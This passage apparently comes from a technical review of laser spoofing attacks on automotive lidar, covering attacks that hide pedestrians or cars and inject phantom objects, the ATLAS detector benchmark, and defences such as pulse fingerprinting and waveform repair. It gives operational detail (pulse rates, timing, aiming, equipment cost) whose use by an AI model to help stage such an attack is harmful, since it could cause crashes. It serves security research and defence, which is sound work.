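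In an outdoor test, Apollo's PointPillars failed to detect five real cars for more than ten seconds. Timing randomisation made cars harder to hide. When the researchers simulated the attack on several detectors, its success rate was 35% lower on average for the Helios than for the VLP-16. Sato and colleagues rate timing randomisation as a strong defence against removal as well as injection. But the Helios had little advantage in a driving simulator, where Apollo drove at 40 km/h towards a stationary car. When the attack began at least 18 m from the car, Apollo crashed in every run with the VLP-16, the VLP-32c and the Helios. It never crashed in 70 runs with the XT32, even when the attack began closer.

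A simple relay attack can also remove objects from a flash lidar, which lights up a wide area at once. On the Leddar Pixell, the attack moved a whole row of points far beyond their true distance, so anything in that row disappeared from its real place.

### Matching a fingerprint by chance

The XT32 sends a pair of pulses for each measurement and varies the interval between them. It probably accepts a return only if the interval matches the one it sent, within a small tolerance. The attacker can't know the interval in advance, but if he sends enough pulses, the spacing between two of them may match it by chance.

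Suppose the attack pulses arrive a time T apart, and the sensor accepts an error of ±e. After receiving one pulse, the sensor waits for its partner during a window of length 2e. If the interval is unrelated to the attacker's rhythm, the chance that one of his pulses falls into that window is

P = min(1, 2e/T).

A hypothetical tolerance of ±5 ns gives a 10 ns window. Pulses 500 ns apart would match 2% of the time, those 100 ns apart 10%, and those 10 ns apart every time. The formula assumes that each pulse is stronger than the true echo.

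Sato and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2025 as a hypothesis, since manufacturers don't publish how their fingerprints work. Their measurements support it, as faster pulses got past the check more often until the laser became too weak.

The formula gives P, the chance of removing a single point. When the pulses don't match, the lidar keeps the true point, so a 10% chance leaves about 90% of a pedestrian's points intact. In the group's later driving tests, the detector seemed to miss a pedestrian reliably only when the attack removed at least 95% of the pedestrian's points. A removal attack therefore needs P close to 1.

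An injection attack may need far fewer matches than a removal attack. In the 2024 study's simulation, only 100 random points of a false car got past the fingerprint check, yet the attack's success fell by just 3% on average. Fingerprints as simple as the XT32's may therefore protect much better against removal than against injection.

Stronger fingerprints are possible, but they reduce the lidar's range. Eye safety limits the total laser power, so if the lidar sends N pulses per measurement, each can have only 1/N of the power. The group estimates that this reduces the range to roughly 1/√N of its original value, so sending four pulses instead of one would halve it.

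### Why rough timing is enough

The attacker can't simply shorten T, because firing faster heats the laser and weakens its pulses. The high-frequency attack of 2024 removed at most about 20% of the points in the attacked area when tested against two lidars with fingerprinting, the XT32 and Hesai's AT128.

The adaptive attack of 2025 fires only while the lidar scans the object the attacker wants to hide. A lidar that turns ten times per second sweeps across a 20° slice in 5.6 ms. If the attacker also skips the parts of the scan that pass above or below the object, the laser can stay off about 97% of the time. Because it cools between bursts, it can fire pulses within each burst at more than 25 times the rate of the earlier attack and still keep them strong enough.

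The attacker needs to know when the lidar will face the object, but not when it will fire each shot. Sato and colleagues call this "weak synchronisation". Timing randomisation shifts each shot by about a microsecond or less, which makes almost no difference to a burst that lasts several milliseconds. A fingerprint doesn't hide the timing of the sweep, because the attacker can detect the lidar's light each time it passes.

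Indoors, the adaptive attack removed all the AT128's points and 96% of the XT32's within an area 20° wide and 16° high. When the researchers widened the area to 60°, removal fell to 90% on the AT128 and 38% on the XT32, because the attack laser had less idle time. Outdoors, they hid a real car 12 m from the XT32, and Apollo's PointPillars missed it 98% of the time over 15 seconds. A third lidar with fingerprinting, the Livox Mid-360, had such a lenient check that the older attack could remove all its points.

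### From 110 m away at 60 km/h

Sato's group then tested both attacks on a private test road. The spoofer and a pedestrian were 10 m apart, each 2 m from the lane. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards them at up to 60 km/h. The spoofer began aiming when the car was about 110 m away. The researchers measured the results from 70 m before the pedestrian, where the car had reached its full speed.

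The headline result, a success rate of at least 96% down to 20 m, comes from the plain high-frequency attack on the Horizon, which has no fingerprinting. For the AT128, which does, the adaptive attack's results were less consistent. The table gives both success rates at 60 km/h, along with how often the detector found the pedestrian when there was no attack:

| Distance to the pedestrian | Horizon: attack succeeded | Horizon: detected without attack | AT128: attack succeeded | AT128: detected without attack |
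|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 32% |

The figures for the Horizon are convincing because, without an attack, its detector always found the pedestrian between 10 and 40 m. On the AT128, the detector often missed him even without an attack. At 20 to 30 m, it missed him about half the time with or without the attack, so the attack made practically no difference to detection. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to scans in which their receiver did not pick up the lidar's light, so the burst never started. They suggest predicting the next burst from earlier scans, but did not test this.

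They chose 20 m as the critical distance because a car needs that much to brake from 60 km/h. This leaves out the system's reaction time. With a one-second delay, the car would travel another 17 m and need 37 m in total. Hiding the pedestrian until the car is 40 m away is therefore more dangerous than the 20 m mark suggests, though a car that braked at 30 m would still hit him more slowly.

Neither attack became noticeably less successful at higher speeds. A faster car also passes through the danger zone sooner. At 60 km/h, it travels from 70 m to 20 m away in three seconds, enough time for about 30 lidar scans at ten scans per second.

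The group also used PLA-LiDAR's method to inject a false wall in front of the moving car, which carried an older lidar with a predictable firing pattern. When the car was traveling at 60 km/h, the wall contained about 1,000 points on average at a distance of 20 to 30 m. The car was not running driving software, so the test did not show whether such software would brake for the wall.

### A crash at walking pace

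In separate tests at much lower speeds, Sato and colleagues used a small experimental vehicle controlled by Autoware software. They first placed an inflatable model of an SUV on a private road. Without the attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m before the model. Under attack, it failed to detect the model and drove into it at about 5 km/h. In a second test, the vehicle drove at up to 15 km/h, stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack continued.

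These were closed-loop tests, in which the software controlled the vehicle and each movement changed what the lidar measured next. Sato and colleagues describe them as the first spoofing attacks on lidar against a vehicle actually controlled by a popular driving system. They differed from the fast drives in several ways:

| | Fast drives | Crash test |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Up to 60 km/h | About 5 km/h |
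| Driver | A person | Autoware |
| Lidar | Horizon or AT128, both newer models | VLP-32c, a first-generation model |
| Object detection | Livox's detector or PointPillars | Clustering of nearby points, without a neural network |
| Hidden object | Pedestrian beside the lane | Inflatable car in the vehicle's path |

The crash shows that removing lidar points can cause a real vehicle to hit something. The fast drives show that a roadside attacker can keep a laser aimed at the lidar of a vehicle moving at 60 km/h. Sato and colleagues consider a crash at high speed "very likely to be feasible", and their results make it plausible. But software did not control the vehicle in any of the high-speed tests, and the vehicle that crashed did not use a learned detector.

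The low speed made the attack easier in some ways, but it also meant that the model had to stay hidden almost until impact, because a vehicle at 5 km/h can stop within a few tens of centimetres. At 60 km/h, the attack has to last only until it is too late to brake.

### How practical the attack is

The work by Sato's group answers some of the practical objections to spoofing that *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* raised in 2026. High-frequency pulses need no synchronisation, and in the high-speed driving tests the spoofer kept its pulses on the lidar for several seconds. The group sees no major technical obstacle to using its system on public roads, though several practical limits remain after the tests.

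Aiming from far away is hard because a 1° error moves the beam 1.7 m at a distance of 100 m. An ordinary camera with a trained detector could not find the lidar even from 10 m away, so the group tracked the infrared light that the lidar emits. The group also widened its beam to allow for aiming errors. The full system removed 97% of the pedestrian's points at 20 to 30 m, compared with 61% for a single narrower beam.

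The road was straight and flat, the researchers knew the height of the lidar, and their device turned only from side to side. They argue that fast roads are mostly flat and straight, but even a slight hill could matter, because a 1% change in slope raises or lowers a lidar 100 m away by 1 m. Vertical tracking could correct for this, and earlier systems did it at low speed, but nobody in these studies tried it at 60 km/h.

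The attacks differ in how much the attacker must know about the lidar. The high-frequency attack needs a laser of a suitable wavelength and enough power, but no knowledge of the firing sequence. The adaptive attack also needs the rough timing of the scan, while the 2022 attack needs the exact firing sequence. An attacker can learn this from a commercially available lidar, but some companies, such as Waymo, use their own models. Sato's group could not test those and acknowledges that robotaxi companies may have their own defences.

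Cost is a smaller obstacle. In the slides for their 2025 talk, Sato and colleagues put the cost of the device at $2,300 and the laboratory equipment that runs it at about $10,000. They add that building the system takes a lot of engineering work.

A vehicle with other sensors is harder to deceive, but it isn't clear by how much. The attack system tracks only one lidar. Sato and colleagues argue that an attacker could use several systems at once, but might not need to, because lidars on the same vehicle probably scan mostly separate areas to avoid interference. They did not test this, and their crash test included no camera or radar that could have detected the obstacle. The fusion results from 2022 suggest a camera may not help if the software also requires lidar points, but radar or a different fusion rule might.

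The high-frequency attacks also scatter points in a random pattern that rarely occurs in normal driving, and Sato and colleagues think software could detect it fairly easily. The vehicle could then slow down, which would make a crash less likely but still let the attacker disrupt traffic.

Electromagnetic injection, as in PhantomLidar, acts on the lidar's electronics instead of its optics, so an optical filter or a rare laser wavelength would not stop it, though shielding might. Radio waves spread out more than a laser beam from a device of the same size, so the attacker would probably have to come closer or use much more power.

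None of these studies reports an attack on a vehicle in commercial service. One could have gone unnoticed, since an operator without the raw lidar data might not recognise that an attack had caused a vehicle to miss an obstacle. Before publishing the 2025 results, Sato and colleagues informed five lidar suppliers and eight self-driving vehicle developers. One car manufacturer asked them to delay publication so it could investigate the impact.

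## How newer detectors respond to spoofed lidar data (2026)

Most lidar spoofing studies tested PointPillars, SECOND or other early detectors. Newer detectors are more accurate, and many combine several scans. In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues released ATLAS, a set of recorded drives with simulated attacks, and used it to test nine detectors published between 2021 and 2026. The more accurate detectors generally performed better when an attack removed a real car's points, but they also reported more phantom cars. Zhang and colleagues attribute the phantoms to a common training method, though their evidence is indirect.

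### False cars and missing points in recorded drives

ATLAS starts from 195 drives of about 20 seconds each in the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection recorded at ten scans per second. Zhang and colleagues altered these drives without using a physical spoofer, making six versions with injected cars and six with points removed, for a total of more than 460,000 scans.

The injection attacks add lidar points of real vehicles, copied from Waymo scans, to other scenes. The easy setting uses 100 to 200 points, the medium one 300 to 500, and the hard one 500 to 1,000. In half of the versions, the phantom stays 15 to 20 m ahead of the vehicle, as if the attacker were driving alongside. In the other half, it stays in one place like a parked car, and the vehicle gets within 15 to 20 m of it only in the last scan of the attack. If the vehicle drives at 10 m/s, this phantom first appears about 31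 m farther away than in the last scan.

A step called ray casting then fits the false points to the directions in which the lidar fires. It divides the surroundings into 64 rows, one for each laser beam, and 2,651 directions around the vehicle. A false point replaces the real points in its direction if it is nearer than all of them, although in 1% of cases the nearest real point is kept as a second echo. A dense phantom therefore casts a shadow, as a real car would. The program discards a false point that lies behind all the real points in its direction, so ATLAS can't reproduce the frustum attack of Hallyburton and colleagues, which places false points behind a real car.

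For the removal attacks, the program follows a real vehicle and deletes points from a sector aimed at it, 16° high and between 10° and 60° wide. The share of points it deletes comes from the indoor tests of the adaptive attack by Sato's group:

| Width of the sector | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° | 50° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points removed | 97% | 100% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 90% |

The widest sectors leave one point in ten, so they make the target easier to detect than the 20° sector does.

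The simulated removal attack also fails to start on some scans, with a probability that depends on distance. Zhang and colleagues took these probabilities from the success rates in road tests by Sato's group. Those rates also depended on how well the detector found the pedestrian, so they only roughly indicate how often the laser fails to fire. The published removal rates exclude scans on which the attack didn't start, so an attacker on the road would succeed less often.

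Each drive alternates between 32 clean scans and 32 scans scheduled for attack, with each block lasting 3.2 seconds. None of the nine detectors uses a history longer than 32 scans, so each attack block is long enough that false data can fill any detector's entire history.

### Phantoms accepted and cars lost

Both attacks use an overlap threshold of 0.7. An injection succeeds only if a predicted box matches the phantom this closely, and a removal succeeds if no predicted box matches the real vehicle this closely. The table gives the success rates for the hardest injection setting with a stationary phantom and for the 60° removal sector. Average precision is the detector's score on unaltered scans.

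| Detector | Scans used | Average precision | Injection success | Removal success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| LoGoNet (with camera) | 1 | 68.6 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
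| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a 20° sector, removal succeeded in 94% to 100% of attempts against every detector, as expected, since that setting leaves no points in the sector.

Zhang and colleagues ranked the detectors by their resistance to each kind of attack and found a strong negative correlation between the two rankings (R² = 0.87). They conclude that stronger detectors withstand removal better but are more vulnerable to injection. In the table, however, the number of scans matters more than accuracy. DSVT is almost as accurate as MSF-8f, but its attack results are much closer to CenterPoint's. Giving CenterPoint four scans instead of one raises injection success from 0.32 to 0.45 but improves average precision by only 3.4 points.

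A detector's accuracy still has some effect on whether spoofing succeeds. When the phantom moves with the vehicle, the hard injection setting succeeds 10% of the time against CenterPoint and 28% against DSVT, though both use a single scan. The four multi-scan detectors are also closely related. PTT and both versions of MSF use CenterPoint-4f to propose objects, so a weakness in CenterPoint-4f can affect all four.

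CenterPoint-4f merges the points from four scans into one cloud, which could make a stationary phantom more convincing. In the hard setting, the merged phantom can have up to 4,000 points. A phantom that moves with the vehicle would smear in the merged cloud, as a moving car does. But stationary phantoms were also more successful against CenterPoint with a single scan, so merging can't fully explain the difference. Stationary phantoms spend much of the attack farther away, where the same number of points looks more like a real car.

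The strict overlap rule may exaggerate the contrast between the two attacks. A detector that draws a poor box around the phantom counts as resistant to injection, even if the vehicle would brake for that box. If the detector draws an equally poor box around a real car, the removal attack counts as successful. A detector that never reported anything would get a perfect score against injection and the worst possible score against removal.

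Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, criticise a related practice of counting objects that the detector already missed without an attack. This inflates attack success rates, especially against weak detectors, and the removal formula in ATLAS does not correct for it. When the researchers excluded such objects from their own tests, two recent detectors were still as vulnerable overall as two older ones. Those attacks edited the point cloud digitally, mostly with white-box access, so the results provide little evidence about spoofing itself.

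*ATLAS-nuScenes*, a version of the benchmark for another set of drives, requires an overlap of only 0.3. Detector results on it could show how much the strict rule matters, but its release contains none.

### Why average precision barely moved

The hardest stationary phantoms fooled MSF-8f in 54% of attempts, but its average precision fell only from 74.4 to 74.1. CenterPoint's average precision fell by half a point, and PTT's did not fall.

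Average precision counts every object in every scan, and each attacked scan contains one phantom. If a detector correctly finds 20 vehicles per scan, it reports 2,000 real vehicles over 100 scans. About half of the scans contain a phantom, so a success rate of 54% adds only about 27 false vehicles. The benchmark also averages its score over several classes of object, while all the phantoms are vehicles. A phantom in the vehicle's path can cause an emergency stop, but it has the same weight in the score as a false car in a distant car park.

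Removal had a larger effect on the score. With a 30° sector, CenterPoint's average precision fell from 65.7 to 60.0, probably because a sector that wide also erases other objects near the target.

Confidence scores don't separate the phantoms from real cars either. Many phantoms passed a cut-off of 0.7, and their scores rose with the number of false points. PHiM was an exception, with most of its scores below 0.4 when the phantom moved with the vehicle. Real cars that the detectors still found during a removal attack mostly scored lower. For most sector widths, fewer than 20% of these cars stayed above 0.7, so the same cut-off would discard most of them.

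### The weight of the newest scan

A detector that uses several scans could in principle notice that a car has suddenly appeared or vanished. Zhang and colleagues tested how much the older scans affect detection by tracking the attack's success rate from the first attacked scan to the last.

With a 40° removal sector, the attack on CenterPoint-4f succeeded about 47% of the time when only the newest of its four scans was attacked. The success rate rose to about 90% when all four were attacked, then fell to about 15% when the newest scan was clean again but the other three were still corrupted. The success rate against PTT fell just as abruptly, from about 85% to 10%, although 31 of the 32 entries in its history still came from attacked scans.

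The older scans help at first. In the same setting, CenterPoint with a single scan lost the target 95% of the time, about twice as often as the four-scan version did on the first attacked scan. But an attacker who continues the attack for four scans, or 0.4 seconds, removes most of this advantage.

Zhang and colleagues explain that multi-scan detectors usually propose objects first and use earlier scans afterwards, mainly to refine the boxes. A new object doesn't have to be consistent with the earlier scans to be accepted. The motion checks 3D-TC2 and ADoPT, by contrast, treat an object as suspicious if it is missing from earlier scans.

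LoGoNet similarly adds image features to the lidar features but doesn't check whether the camera also shows the object. The hardest stationary phantoms fooled it in 37% of attempts, slightly more often than they fooled CenterPoint, which has no camera. With a 20° removal sector, the attack hid the target car every time, even though the simulation left the car in the camera image. LoGoNet is just one design, and Hallyburton's group had found that three of the four fusion detectors it tested rejected most ordinary phantoms in open view.

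### Pasted cars in the training data

Zhang and colleagues point to ground-truth sampling, a standard way of enlarging training data, to explain why accurate detectors accept phantoms. Many training scans contain few examples of some objects, such as cyclists, so the training software copies the points of labelled objects from other scans and pastes them into the current one. The detector learns to count these pasted objects as correct detections.

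According to *Real3D-Aug* (2022), this method of pasting objects into training scans first appeared with the detector SECOND. The software pastes each object unchanged and removes it if it collides with another, but doesn't check whether the lidar could have seen it there. A pasted car can thus have road points behind it that a solid car would have blocked. A detector that treated such points as a sign of a false car would score worse in training, so training discourages it from using them that way. Injected phantoms often have points behind them that a solid object would have blocked, too.

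Results from two other papers on training methods support parts of this argument, though neither result involves an attacker. *Real-Aug* (2023) found that ordinary pasting creates scan patterns that no lidar produces, and that more realistic pasting reduced false detections in its example scenes. *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors* (2024) found that pasting made detectors worse at finding pedestrians or cars in some tests on data from a different lidar or dataset.

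Realistic pasting is even harder for detectors that also use a camera. *MLF-DET* (2023) describes pasting the corresponding image patch along with the lidar points, so that the camera and lidar data match. Without the patch, training would reward the detector for reporting cars that don't appear in the image.

The simulation may make the link between pasting and injection look stronger than it would with a physical spoofer. ATLAS makes its phantoms by copying labelled Waymo vehicles into other Waymo scenes, much as the training software does. A physical spoofer's copies are less accurate, as tests by Sato's group showed, so a detector trained on clean copies might reject some of the spoofed ones.

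Pasting alone also can't explain why CenterPoint accepts more phantoms with four scans than with one, if both versions were trained the same way. Sun's group had already offered a different reason why detectors accept cars in impossible places, which is that networks respond mainly to local patterns.

### An indirect test with predicted occupancy

Zhang and colleagues considered one other explanation, that false data enters a detector's memory and causes more errors in later scans. To tell the two explanations apart, they built a module called Latent Occupancy Tracking (LOT) and added it to PHiM, which processes each scan in sectors as the lidar turns.

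From the previous sectors, LOT predicts which parts of the next one contain objects. It then averages this prediction with the new measurement:

X_final = 0.5 · X_current + 0.5 · X_forecast.

Here X_current is the occupancy map computed from the new points and X_forecast is the predicted map. LOT discards low-confidence places before the detector runs, so it might remove a phantom that doesn't fit the predicted map.

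Removal attacks became slightly less successful. With a 60° sector, the success rate fell from 87% to 82%, but with a 20° sector it stayed above 99%. Injection became more successful in five of the six settings. Zhang and colleagues put the increase at about 3 percentage points, but the average over their six settings is 2.4 points, with individual changes from −0.6 to +5.7.

They argue that pasting is the more likely cause, because LOT's predictions stay within a single scan and so errors can't have built up over time. But the experiment suggests another explanation. LOT also raised PHiM's average precision on clean scans from 49.0 to 54.3, so the detector may have found more false cars because it had become better at finding real ones.

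The experiment used one detector, trained on a twentieth of the Waymo data and tested on a fifth of the attacked data. More importantly, Zhang and colleagues report no results for a detector trained without pasting. Training the same detector with and without pasting, then attacking both versions, would test the effect directly. *Group Regression for Query Based Object Detection and Tracking* (2023) turns pasting off for the last five rounds of training in case unnatural placements harm the model. Attacking a detector trained this way before and after those rounds would show whether they change how often it detects phantoms.

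### Spoofing the vehicle's position

False lidar points can also mislead systems that have no learned detector. Many robots and vehicles work out their own movement by scan matching, in which a program looks for the shift and rotation that best align a new scan with earlier ones. It pairs nearby points from the new and earlier scans and minimises the distances between them. If enough of the points are false, the best alignment gives the wrong movement.

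*SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world attack of this kind on a lidar robot travelling a long distance. The attack relied on finding places where scan matching is fragile, typically those with few distinctive shapes. *D-SLAMSpoof* extends it to city streets and indoor spaces, where many walls and corners normally keep the position estimate accurate. The attacker injects a false flat wall or corner and moves it back and forth. Scan matching ignores pairs of points that are too far apart, so each step must be small enough for the false points to be matched, much as a false car must move gradually to pass a tracker's residual test.

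The simulations used 100 attacker positions on each of three routes and counted an attack as successful if it caused a position error of at least 3 m. On average, a stationary false wall succeeded in 22.8% of attempts and a moving one in 87.2%. In an indoor test with a real laser and a VLP-16 lidar, the moving wall succeeded nearly every time against three scan-matching programs. That rate comes from running each program 100 times on the recorded data with different random starting values, not from 100 separate physical attacks. The attack needs a predictable lidar, and *D-SLAMSpoof* acknowledges that randomising the lidar's timing or fingerprinting its pulses may limit it.

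Two of the three programs, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM, already combine the lidar with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and can't be affected by false light. As with LoGoNet's camera, adding a second sensor did not stop the attack. *D-SLAMSpoof* therefore proposes a defence that keeps the scan-matching and inertial estimates separate. It switches to the inertial estimate when the two disagree too much on speed and direction, then restarts scan matching after the attack. In simulation, the defence detected 97% of the errors caused by spoofing, and 96% of its alarms were correct. Inertial estimates drift as small errors add up, so a long attack could still leave the vehicle lost. The alarm settings also have to be tuned in advance, which is difficult when the route is unknown.

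## Sensors that recognise their own pulses, and models that restore lost points (2025 to 2026)

A check on the finished point cloud can at most detect a removal attack. The lidar usually keeps only the strongest peak from each shot, so if an attack pulse is stronger than the real echo, the echo is discarded before any software receives the points.

*A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) called a defence that can pick out the real signals among the false ones "even more appealing" than one that only detects the attack. Researchers at Keio University in Japan have since tried to build such defences into the sensor. Their group developed the high-frequency removal attacks, so they know the threat well, but they have tested their defences mainly against their own attack.

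### A rhythm in the received light

The high-frequency attack works because its pulses arrive so often, which also makes it stand out in the raw signal. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) presented a detector that looks for the attack's frequency pattern in the lidar's raw timing data. Slides from the same laboratory, *LiDARセキュリティ最前線(2025年)* (Yoshioka Lab, 2025), describe a detector of this kind. The detector joins the recorded light from several shots, subtracts the average, and applies a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into the frequencies it contains. If any frequency is stronger than a set threshold, the detector reports an attack.

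Pulses that arrive a time T apart produce a peak at the frequency 1/T, so pulses one microsecond apart produce one at 1 MHz. The lidar's own echoes have no regular spacing, because a shot usually returns only one or two, at times that depend on the object's distance. The attack pulses also have to be stronger than the echoes, which makes the peak taller. But a receive window of two microseconds holds only two or three pulses at this rate, too few for a clear pattern. In the laboratory's tests, joining at least two shots raised the detection rate by 5%.

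Raising the threshold reduced false alarms faster than it reduced detections, so Yoshioka Lab concludes that a well-chosen threshold can give a high detection rate with few false alarms. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues write in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) that Suzuki's detector has a success rate of at least 90%, even when the car is at cruising speed.

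An attacker could blur the peak by spacing his pulses irregularly. Yoshida and colleagues did this in their own simulated attacks, where they shifted each pulse at random by up to a fifth of the interval in either direction. They say that this disrupts the patterns a frequency filter could use, but the peak would still keep a fraction

sin(0.4π)/(0.4π) ≈ 0.76

of its height, so the detector might still find it. A synchronised attack would probably be harder to detect this way, because a single false pulse per shot has no more rhythm than an ordinary echo.

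### A fingerprint in time and strength

Existing pulse fingerprints rely on the interval between two pulses, which fast attack pulses can match by chance. In its 2025 slides, Yoshioka Lab proposed adding a second secret, the relative strength of the two pulses. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* presents a prototype chip designed for this method.

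For shot number k, the lidar picks two values at random, the interval Δt_k between its two pulses and the ratio of their strengths, r_k = A₁/A₂. It then measures the interval Δt′ and the ratio r′ of each pair of pulses it receives. It accepts a pair only if both conditions hold:

|Δt′ − Δt_k| ≤ τ and |r′ − r_k| ≤ ε.

Here τ and ε are the errors that the lidar tolerates.

The lidar can't predict how strong an echo will be, because that depends on the object's distance and surface and on the weather. But both pulses follow the same path to the same spot within a few hundred nanoseconds, during which a car at 30 m/s moves about a hundredth of a millimetre. They therefore lose the same share of their light. If a fraction a of each pulse comes back, the ratio is

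r′ = aA₁/(aA₂) = A₁/A₂ = r_k,

whatever the value of a. This holds only while the receiver responds in proportion to the light. A saturated receiver can measure two different pulses as equally strong.

Suppose the lidar sends two pulses 300 ns apart with strengths of 5 and 3, a ratio of 1.67. It tolerates an error of 10 ns in the interval and 0.2 in the ratio (both figures are invented for this example). Four kinds of pair would then fare as follows:

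| Pair received | Interval | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lidar's own echo, near or far | 300 ns | 1.67 | Accepted |
| Two equally strong attack pulses | 290 ns | 1.00 | Rejected, though the interval matches |
| The lidar's own echo, with the first pulse doubled by an overlapping attack pulse | 300 ns | 3.33 | Rejected, so the true point is lost |
| Relayed copy of both pulses | 300 ns | 1.67 | Accepted |

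The relayed copy passes even if the attacker amplifies it, because both pulses grow by the same factor. According to the chip paper, relays require an additional defence. A fingerprint can't expose a roadside mirror either, since a mirror returns the sensor's own pulses, as Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) point out in *MirrorGuard*.

An attacker who doesn't relay could vary the strength of his pulses and hope for a match. The chip paper considers it very difficult to match the interval and the ratio together in the time available, but the difficulty depends on how many pairs arrive. If 20 pairs in one receive window had the right interval, and each had a 10% chance of the right ratio, the chance of at least one false match would be

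1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

A narrower tolerance would lower this figure, but would also make the lidar reject more of its own echoes when noise distorts the ratio.

### Keeping 73% of the points

The chip's designers tested the idea indoors, with a pedestrian 40 m away and the high-frequency removal attack aimed at the prototype. When there was no attack, every measurement succeeded with or without the fingerprint. Under attack, 73% succeeded with the fingerprint and none succeeded without it.

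To test these fingerprints, the team used the prototype to scan the scene twice under attack, with the laser at a different strength each time, and applied the strength check to the recorded data afterwards. The experiment therefore supports the principle, but doesn't show that the lidar can send a random pair and authenticate it within a single shot. Outdoor tests and tests of other attacks are still to come.

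The method avoids some of the cost of a longer pulse code. Because eye safety limits the total laser power, Sato and colleagues regard the simple fingerprints in today's lidars as unavoidable. By the square-root rule for range, going from two equal pulses to three would reduce the range to

√(2/3) ≈ 82%.

An uneven pair costs range too, because the lidar has to detect the weaker pulse. At a ratio of 5:3, that pulse has 3/8 of the power instead of half, and the range falls to

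√(0.375/0.5) ≈ 87%.

At this ratio, the second secret reduces range slightly less than a third pulse would. The prototype's laser can vary its strength from 10% to 100%, but at 10:1 the range would drop to about 43%. A designer who wants many distinguishable ratios therefore has to give up range or measure strength very precisely.

In tests without an attack, the prototype measured bright surfaces at up to 120 m and dark ones at up to 50 m. The chip paper attributes this limit to the optics of the test set-up.

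### Echoes buried under attack pulses

Another way to recover the lost points is to use each shot's full waveform, which lidars normally discard. This record of light strength over the whole receive window often still contains the true echo as a smaller peak among the attack pulses. Yoshida and colleagues trained a neural network, PULSAR-Net, to find the attack pulses so that software can remove them.

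The network relies mainly on comparing signals across receivers in lidars that fire several lasers at once. An attacker's beam is wider than the lidar when it arrives, so all the receivers measuring at that moment record the same false pulses. Their true echoes usually differ because each laser hits a different spot. To send each receiver its own pattern from 100 m away, an attacker would have to aim several beams less than 1 mm wide at a moving sensor, which Yoshida and colleagues consider infeasible.

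Yoshida and colleagues tried averaging the waveforms that the lidar recorded at the same moment and subtracting the average from each, but this recovered less than half of the points. The subtraction left traces of the attack pulses, which the lidar registered as points, and it weakened the true echoes.

PULSAR-Net instead labels every moment of every waveform as background, true echo or attack pulse. If A is the recorded waveform and M is 1 wherever the network finds an attack pulse and 0 elsewhere, the cleaned waveform is

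A · (1 − M).

The lidar's usual search for the strongest peak then produces the points.

Public driving datasets contain only finished point clouds, so the researchers constructed waveforms for training. They turned each point from KITTI or nuScenes into a smooth pulse, timed to when its echo would arrive and with a height based on its recorded intensity. They then added noise and a train of strong attack pulses, whose random variations in timing and strength were the same for all lasers that fire together. From each dataset, they used 1,000 scenes for training and 100 for testing, with the attack covering a 90° sector ahead of the vehicle.

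They set the signal strengths so that the attack succeeded at least 95% of the time but the true echoes remained measurable. The results therefore don't cover an attack that saturates the receiver and leaves no echo to recover.

### From recovered points to detected objects

In the simulated tests, a point counted as recovered if it lay within 0.5 m of its original distance. The table also gives the average precision of PointPillars in the attacked sector:

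| Condition | nuScenes: points recovered | nuScenes: detection score | KITTI: points recovered | KITTI: detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 69.9 | – | 57.5 |
| Attack, no defence | 3% | 0 | 3% | 0 |
| Subtracting the average of 25 lasers | 37% | 1.9 | 42% | 21.8 |
| PULSAR-Net, one laser at a time | 68% | 0.9 | 73% | 15.1 |
| PULSAR-Net, 4 lasers at once | 83% | 60.0 | 90% | 44.1 |
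| PULSAR-Net, 25 lasers at once | 86% | 64.0 | 90% | 48.3 |

Most of the benefit comes from comparing a few lasers that fire together. The detectors CenterPoint, tested on nuScenes, and PV-RCNN, tested on KITTI, recovered less fully than PointPillars did on nuScenes. Even in their best settings, they scored roughly a fifth lower than without the attack.

In the row for one laser at a time, the network recovered 73% of the points on KITTI, the same share that the fingerprint chip preserved, yet PointPillars reached only about a quarter of its normal score. The 73% average includes the road and buildings as well as the cars, so the missing points may be mostly on the cars, and false points around them may confuse the detector further. With the fingerprint, the pedestrian is visible in the chip's point cloud, but nobody has reported running a detector on it.

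PULSAR-Net's performance also depends on its training data. The version trained on nuScenes recovered 82% of the points on KITTI, while the version trained on KITTI recovered only 59% on nuScenes. The researchers used the nuScenes version, unadjusted, for their tests on a real sensor.

### Repairing scans from a real lidar

For these tests, Yoshida and colleagues, three of whom work at Sony Semiconductor Solutions, developed a lidar with a major supplier. It outputs full waveforms and measures with 96 lasers at once. They attacked it with high-frequency pulses in parked and driving scenes, at speeds of up to 30.5 km/h, and marked 3,106 vehicles by hand at distances of 3 to 59 m. The detection scores were:

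| Scene and condition | PointPillars | CenterPoint | PV-RCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, no attack | 49.7 | 67.1 | 44.0 |
| Parked, attack | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Parked, attack and repair | 49.8 | 69.4 | 49.8 |
| Driving, attack | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Driving, attack and repair | 50.7 | 63.1 | 53.8 |

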